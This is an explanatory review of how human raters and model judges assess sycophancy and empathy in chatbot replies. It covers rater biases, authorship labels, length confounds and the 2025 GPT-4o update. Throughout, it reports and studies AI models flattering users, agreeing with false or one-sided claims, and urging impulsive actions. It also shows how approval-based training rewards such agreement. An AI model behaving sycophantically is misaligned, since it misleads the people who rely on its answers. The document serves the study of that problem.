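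Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. They did not check whether the user's beliefs were correct, so some of the effect may come from raters preferring answers that agreed with correct beliefs.

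Despite the small gaps, the bias could be larger in particular comparisons. On invalid moral claims, the Chatbot Arena gap is 23.4 points, and those are the cases where a prompt for franker advice would change the answers. The labels are also noisy. When three models labelled the same answers for undue agreement, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.39 to 0.52. Random labelling errors usually shrink a difference, so the true gaps in undue agreement may be somewhat larger than 2 points.

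### What can the person who asked judge?

The person who asked a question knows what they meant, which circumstances they left out and how the answer felt to read, but is badly placed to judge a correction. Someone who holds a false belief will tend to see a true answer as a mistake, and someone asking about their own quarrel has a stake in which side the answer takes.

A third-party rater grades an answer written for someone else, so they have no conduct of their own to defend. With time and sources, they can check facts and notice what the user would rather not hear. But they see only what the user chose to write, so they can't tell whether the advice suits the user's life. Impartial raters can also lack the knowledge to judge an answer, as the crowd workers' trouble with the harder misconceptions shows.

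Instructions can lead third-party raters to judge as users do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked people to read about imagined disputes and take the user's place. These people had no part in the disputes, but they still rated approval more highly. A researcher who tells third-party raters to "imagine that you sent this message" may give them some of the user's bias along with the user's point of view.

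The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment may come from the choice of raters, but the two collections also contain different requests, answers and instructions. A direct test would have the people who wrote the requests and third-party raters grade the same answers, which none of these experiments did.

To test a prompt meant to make a model franker, a researcher can ask users whether each answer addressed their problem and have third-party raters check its claims against reliable sources. The researcher should report the two results separately. The test also needs questions on which the user is right, because if every user is mistaken, a prompt that makes the model contradict everyone will get a perfect score for honesty.

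### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the user ratings probably made the problem worse.

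Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests and gave the new model to a small number of users. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The release process also had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

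In this case, user approval helped shape the model during training and then counted as evidence that the model was good. A test based on approval is unlikely to expose a fault that training for approval helped create. The case is weaker evidence about the experts, who sensed a problem but did not identify it. OpenAI gave no figures for the user test, so the size of the users' preference is unknown.

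The timing of feedback may also have mattered. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some users felt ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless when it would validate any position, while others valued the support.

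But longer use does not always change people's ratings. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants continued to find the sycophantic version more helpful than the neutral one. The sycophantic group also reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group), which ratings of the model's answers would not have measured.

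### Do model judges escape the problem?

A model judge may pick up a bias towards agreement even though it has no stake in the argument, because developers train many models on human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how this can happen. If the people who label training data lean towards agreement, the reward that a model learns from their choices can favour agreement over correctness. Training then makes sycophantic answers more common if they are overrepresented among the highest-reward answers.

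Even so, a model may be less sycophantic as a judge than in conversation. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a user's counterargument when the user sent it as a follow-up message than when the models evaluated both arguments together. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' replies to users with the same models' independent judgments. The models softened or withheld criticism in their replies but rarely switched from disagreement to agreement.

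Both results are further reasons to have the judge grade in a new conversation. The grading instructions should also not reveal what the researcher hopes to find. Sharma and colleagues showed that models gave more positive feedback on a text when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. Telling a judge that one answer comes from "our improved method" could have the same effect, though they did not test this.

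Grading criteria can also reintroduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then used rubrics for 20 such values to train copies of a small Llama model. These copies agreed when they shouldn't have in 39.9% of test cases, versus 36.9% for copies trained on rubrics that favoured the opposite values.

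That difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. But a researcher who asks for "supportive" answers may penalise a franker method without meaning to. Writing the rubric in advance would not prevent this, and switching judges might not reveal it, because every judge would apply the same criterion.

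When Sharma and colleagues added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation, the preference model selected fewer sycophantic replies. Models can also identify sycophancy when asked specific questions. In *ELEPHANT*, GPT-4o judged whether replies validated the user, avoided clear guidance or accepted the user's assumptions, and it matched the majority of three human experts at least 83% of the time on each question. To test whether a prompt makes replies franker, a researcher can therefore give the judge the correct answer and ask whether each reply corrected the user's mistake, instead of asking which reply is better.

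## What shapes human ratings of empathy?

Empathy is harder to grade than factual accuracy because how a reply makes someone feel is part of what the researcher wants to measure. A drug dose, by contrast, is right or wrong regardless of how the reader feels about it. If a grieving user feels understood after reading a reply, that reaction is evidence that the reply worked, so dismissing it as noise would discard part of the result.

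Perceived empathy is a reader's judgment of how understood or cared for a reply would make its recipient feel. It is separate from whether the advice is sound. For example, a rater could give a high empathy score to "It makes sense that you're scared, and you can safely stop taking the tablets," even though following that advice could put the user in hospital.

Ratings of empathy and quality tend to rise together. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 people rate replies to medical questions. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern as ratings of empathy. The replies that scored well may have been better in every way, or their warmth may have raised all the ratings. Ruben and colleagues did not check whether the advice was medically correct, so their results can't separate these explanations.

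### Do longer replies seem more caring?

Interest in comparing chatbots' empathy with doctors' grew after Ayers, Poliak and colleagues published a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2023. They compared physicians' replies to 195 questions on a Reddit medical forum with ChatGPT's replies to the same questions. Three clinicians, not the patients, rated the replies and found the chatbot's more empathic.

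Ruben and colleagues reused 65 of those questions with online participants, who imagined being the patient. On a five-point scale, the participants rated the chatbot's replies 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Trained assistants who didn't know who had written the replies also scored them on a three-point scale, giving the physicians' replies 2.42 for seeming hurried and the chatbot's 1.11. The chatbot's replies contained more validation of the patient's feelings (1.81 against 1.19) and more medical information (2.07 against 1.51).

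A short reply is likely to seem hurried, and it has less room for validation or information. The gap in empathy ratings could therefore come from what the chatbot wrote, how much it wrote, or both. The physicians were also answering strangers for free, so their replies may differ from what they would write to their own patients.

The replies being compared can differ greatly in length. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared advice about medicines, the median reply was 77 words for physicians and 186 for a chatbot. The study still concluded that the physicians outperformed the chatbot, so length alone didn't decide the result.

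An older experiment suggests that a model can do worse with raters when it has to be brief. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Zephyr, to write more empathetic replies. Raters with a background in psychology or social work compared its replies with those of the original Zephyr and with replies by people. The original Zephyr won easily, but its replies were also much longer, averaging 152 characters, compared with 63 for the trained version and 65 for people.

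The researchers then told the original model to write shorter messages and capped its output, which brought its average down to 75 characters. Its large lead disappeared, and on most questions the raters found the trained version at least as empathetic. This doesn't prove that raters reward length itself, because halving a reply also removes some of its content. Ji and colleagues faced the same problem with personas, since length can either bias the grading or be how a method improves an answer.

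### Does it matter who people think wrote the reply?

People respond differently to the same words depending on whether they believe a person or a machine wrote them. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied people who received replies from a human or an AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that people in this study generally found the AI's replies more supportive, but felt more heard when they believed a human had written the reply. When replies were labelled accurately, human and AI replies made people feel equally heard.

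Ruben and colleagues varied the real author and the stated author independently. Each participant read one reply and rated its empathy from 1 to 5:

| Real author | Told "chatbot" | Told "physician" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Physician | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Labeling a reply as a physician's raised its empathy rating by 0.35 points if the chatbot wrote it and by 0.25 if a physician did. When both sets of replies had the same label, the chatbot's scored about 1 point higher, a difference about three times as large as the label's effect. With truthful labels, the chatbot's lead was 0.72 points (3.30 − 2.58), more than a quarter smaller.

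The size of the label effect is less certain because the researchers kept only participants who correctly recalled the stated author. The final sample had 978 people who were told "physician" and 476 who were told "chatbot". If people who disbelieved or overlooked the "chatbot" label were excluded more often, the remaining groups may have differed in more than the label.

Experiments can separate the effect of a label from the effect of the writing by using the same set of texts under each label. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) gave everyone AI-written replies and randomly labelled them as human or AI. According to *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants found the replies labelled as human more empathetic than those labelled as AI, but less empathetic the more they suspected that an AI had edited them.

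*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* found a similar effect in about 1,050 people. They rated advice labelled "human" as more empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and more reliable (by 0.28) than advice labelled "AI". Advice labelled "human + AI" was rated no higher than advice labelled "AI". The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand.

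When one model writes both the method's answers and the baseline's, giving them the same author label should affect their ratings about equally. But readers may still guess whether a human wrote each answer, and a persona can change their guesses. Suppose that believing a human wrote a reply adds 0.3 points to its rating, and that 60% of readers believe this about the persona's replies but only 20% believe it about the plain ones. The persona then gains an average of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 points over the plain replies from these beliefs, even if its words are no more caring.

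### Whose rating is closest to the recipient's?

Ratings also depend on who gives them. A recipient can report whether they felt understood, while a third-party rater has to imagine it, and a trained expert may apply a professional standard the recipient doesn't know. Ruben and colleagues describe a study by Ye, Zweck and colleagues (2024) in which 17 rheumatology patients rated a chatbot's and physicians' replies about equally, but four rheumatologists rated the chatbot's lower.

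The most detailed comparison comes from Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models rated 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. For some of the conversations, the people who received the support had also rated it. On six questions about perceived empathy, the crowdworkers' typical agreement with the recipients, corrected for chance, was 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts.

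So the experts' ratings were further than the crowdworkers' from those of the recipients, the people whose feelings were in question. But Kumar and colleagues warn that recipients and crowdworkers may both rate generously out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if they disagreed about what is empathic.

Suppose a recipient gives reply A 6 out of 7 and reply B 5. A crowdworker gives them 5 and 6, and an expert gives them 3 and 2. The crowdworker's scores are closer to the recipient's, but only the expert prefers the same reply. The expert's severity lowers both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect a comparison of response methods, but the crowdworker's reversal does. A researcher should therefore check whether raters find the same *difference* between two methods as recipients do, not just whether their scores are close.

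Even recipients' ratings aren't conclusive evidence of what people want. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* found that people's choice of whom to turn to didn't match their ratings.

### Is a liking for warmth a liking for flattery?

If people mistake flattery for empathy, a method could raise its empathy score by making the model more sycophantic. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, studied this overlap. They developed a questionnaire with eight items, using ratings from 877 people who read conversations between a user and a chatbot. The items fall into three groups:

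- **Uncritical agreement:** the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint and didn't question it.
- **Obsequiousness:** it flattered the user excessively or seemed eager to please.
- **Excitement:** it seemed enthusiastic about the conversation.

The table shows how strongly each group of items correlated with other ratings of the same chatbot. Each cell gives the results from two separate samples of just under 300 people:

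| Facet | Empathy | Trust | Quality of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 |

People saw enthusiastic chatbots as empathetic, trustworthy and informative. They trusted obsequious ones less and didn't find them more empathetic. Uncritical agreement is the most troubling for a test of empathy, because people found agreeable chatbots more empathetic but no better informed. A method that makes a model agree more could therefore raise its empathy ratings without improving its advice.

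Rehani and colleagues conclude that the warmth people want from AI may be what makes it sycophantic. Their evidence is weaker for excitement, the facet whose ratings differed least between chatbots instructed to be sycophantic and those instructed to challenge the user. In the first of the two samples, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 2.17 for uncritical agreement and 1.85 for obsequiousness. A chatbot can be enthusiastic without flattering anyone. The raters were also onlookers, who may notice flattery more readily than the person receiving it.

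Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, separated warmth from agreement by holding the verdict fixed. They used Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly, with replies telling them that they had. A model rewrote each reply to be more "receptive", for example by acknowledging the poster's perspective, hedging claims and pointing out common ground, while still telling the poster that they were in the wrong.

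After excluding four inattentive participants, the researchers had ratings from 196 people, who each compared five pairs of replies. People rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the receptive versions of model replies 0.13 points higher. The rewrites were almost the same length as the originals, but the researchers also checked for an effect of length with a regression:

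**difference in rating = *a* + *b* × difference in words**

Here *b* is the effect of each extra word, and *a* is the difference that remains when two replies are equally long. If a rewrite has 40 extra words and scores 0.6 points higher, and each extra word adds 0.01 points, length accounts for 0.4 points and *a* is the remaining 0.2. In the experiment, *a* was 1.51 for the human replies and 0.14 for the model replies, so length explained none of the preference.

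Sympathy with the writer didn't explain it either, since the gain for human replies was 1.66 points among participants who thought the writer was in the wrong. People can evidently like having their view taken seriously in a reply without wanting the person replying to give in to them.

The 1.50-point gain probably overstates the effect of receptiveness. GPT-5.6 Terra rewrote the human replies, so participants were also comparing blunt Reddit comments with a model's polished prose. Each model rewrote its own replies, which avoids this problem. Their gain of 0.13 points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24) is therefore more useful for comparing two prompts on one model. It may be small partly because the models' original replies were already more receptive than people's.

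Making a model warmer can also change its advice. Isley and colleagues presented 200 disputes to two models, once from the user's point of view and once in the third person, and counted how often the user's version received the milder judgment, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means the model didn't favour the user on balance. When the researchers asked only for more receptive replies, Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When the models first answered normally and then rewrote the answer without changing its judgment, the scores were 0.48 and 0.50, and the replies were still much more receptive.

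A researcher who tests a "be warm" prompt therefore needs to check the verdicts in the model's answers as well as their tone. If raters find those answers more empathetic, part of the gain may come from the model siding with the user more often.

### How consistently do people and models rate empathy?

Kumar and colleagues used 21 questions from four ways of assessing empathic communication, three of them already established and one that they introduced themselves. They measured agreement with a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Between two experts, the median was 0.58. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, it was 0.60, and between crowdworkers and the experts' median, 0.33. Agreement varied widely between questions:

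| What the rater had to judge | Two experts (median) | Model and experts | Crowdworkers and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Relevance of the reply | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

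Gemini did best when the evidence was visible in the text, such as a question inviting the person to continue. Crowdworkers came closer to the experts on relevance. Both did badly at recognising when a reply dismissed someone's emotions, a fault that is particularly important to catch when testing empathy.

These figures don't quite show that the model was as good as an expert. Gemini's ratings were compared with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any one expert's, while the experts were compared with each other one at a time. A fairer test would compare each expert with the median of the other two, and compare the model with that same median.

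Crowdworkers also gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody has. Four crowdworkers described it in four different ways, as validating, encouraging the person to say more, showing understanding and dismissive. In 48% of the conversations with a reply that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding in that reply. Neither an hour of training nor averaging several crowdworkers' ratings closed the gap with the experts.

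The choice of rater should depend on what is being measured. Experts are better at judging whether a reply uses recognised supportive techniques, and a model checked against their ratings can apply the same standard to thousands of replies. Neither has been shown to be an adequate substitute for asking recipients whether a reply made them feel cared for.

Model judges may also blur distinctions that people make. Rehani and colleagues had GPT-4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete their questionnaire for 838 conversations. All three models easily separated the sycophantic chatbots from the challenging ones, which the researchers count as a success. But people had rated the sycophantic chatbots only about 0.4 points higher for excitement on a five-point scale, compared with 1.9 to 2.2 points higher for the models. The models' ratings seem to reflect one overall impression applied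 to every item. People and models rated overlapping but different sets of conversations, so the size of the contrast is approximate.

### Can a judge mistake length or kindness for sycophancy?

Length can affect a judge's scores for sycophancy as well as people's ratings of empathy. Keough (2026) audited Google's Gemini models in *The Granularity Gap*, collecting 8,830 replies to prompts that invited flattery or undue agreement. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the models tested, scored each reply's sycophancy from 1 to 5.

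In a sample of 1,200 replies, longer ones tended to receive higher sycophancy scores, with a correlation of 0.18. The correlation was 0.55 for prompts in which users claimed authority to support a false statement, and −0.16 for prompts that demanded praise, because the most flattering replies to those were short and gushing. Keough is right that a judge biased only by length would show a positive correlation in every category. But a judge could still be biased against longer replies in every category if the high scores of short, flattering replies outweighed that bias in one of them.

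The audit tested a response method by telling the models to put truth before agreement, which cut their average score from 2.21 to 1.16. If the instruction also shortened their replies, some of that drop could come from length. The size of the drop also depends on the judge. In the replies that DeepSeek V3 regraded, Gemini's scores were 0.43 points higher than DeepSeek's without the instruction but only 0.18 higher with it, so DeepSeek's scores would have shown a drop about 0.25 points smaller. Scores near the minimum of 1 leave judges little room to differ, and the instruction still appears to have had a large effect.

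Keough's human ratings can't resolve this question, because the five raters included Keough and three relatives, and their agreement with each other on the severity scale was only 0.21. The judge's severity scores correlated with theirs at 0.23.

A model judge can also misclassify kindness as sycophancy. When Isley and colleagues rewrote human replies to be more receptive, the new versions scored much higher on common measures of social sycophancy, although 97.9% kept the original verdict. Nearly all the rewrites counted as validating or more positive. An early version of the judge marked one reply as validating the user, although the reply had defended the user's grieving sister. A judge like this could penalise a method that delivers criticism kindly, while human raters reward it for its warmth.

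### Controlling for length, authorship and warmth

A researcher can match length by setting the same word limit for both methods before collecting answers. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human reply. A limit may force one method to leave out something useful, so testing answers without one is also worthwhile. If a method wins only when its answers are longer, the researcher can ask recipients whether the extra text helped them.

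Hiding that a model wrote a reply takes more than removing its name. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, the researchers deleted phrases such as "I am an online chatbot" and asked the model to write as a physician. Raters can still recognize a model by its style. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, the three evaluators identified the chatbot's replies in 98.6% to 100% of cases. Researchers should therefore ask raters after grading who they think wrote each reply, and check whether those guesses differ between the two methods.

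Warmth and accuracy need separate scores. The health-care rubric in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* rates empathy alongside nine other qualities. When assessors used it to rate answers to health questions from Reddit, more than 90% of the ratings for GPT-5 were favourable on seven of the ten qualities. A single overall score would have hidden that empathy and recognising uncertainty were two of the three exceptions.

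Asking raters about empathy and accuracy separately doesn't guarantee independent answers, because a warm tone can still make advice seem more accurate. A researcher can measure this effect by writing a warm and a plain version of the same incorrect advice and having different people rate each version. If the plain version averages 2 out of 5 for accuracy and the warm version averages 3, the warm tone has inflated the accuracy score by one point.
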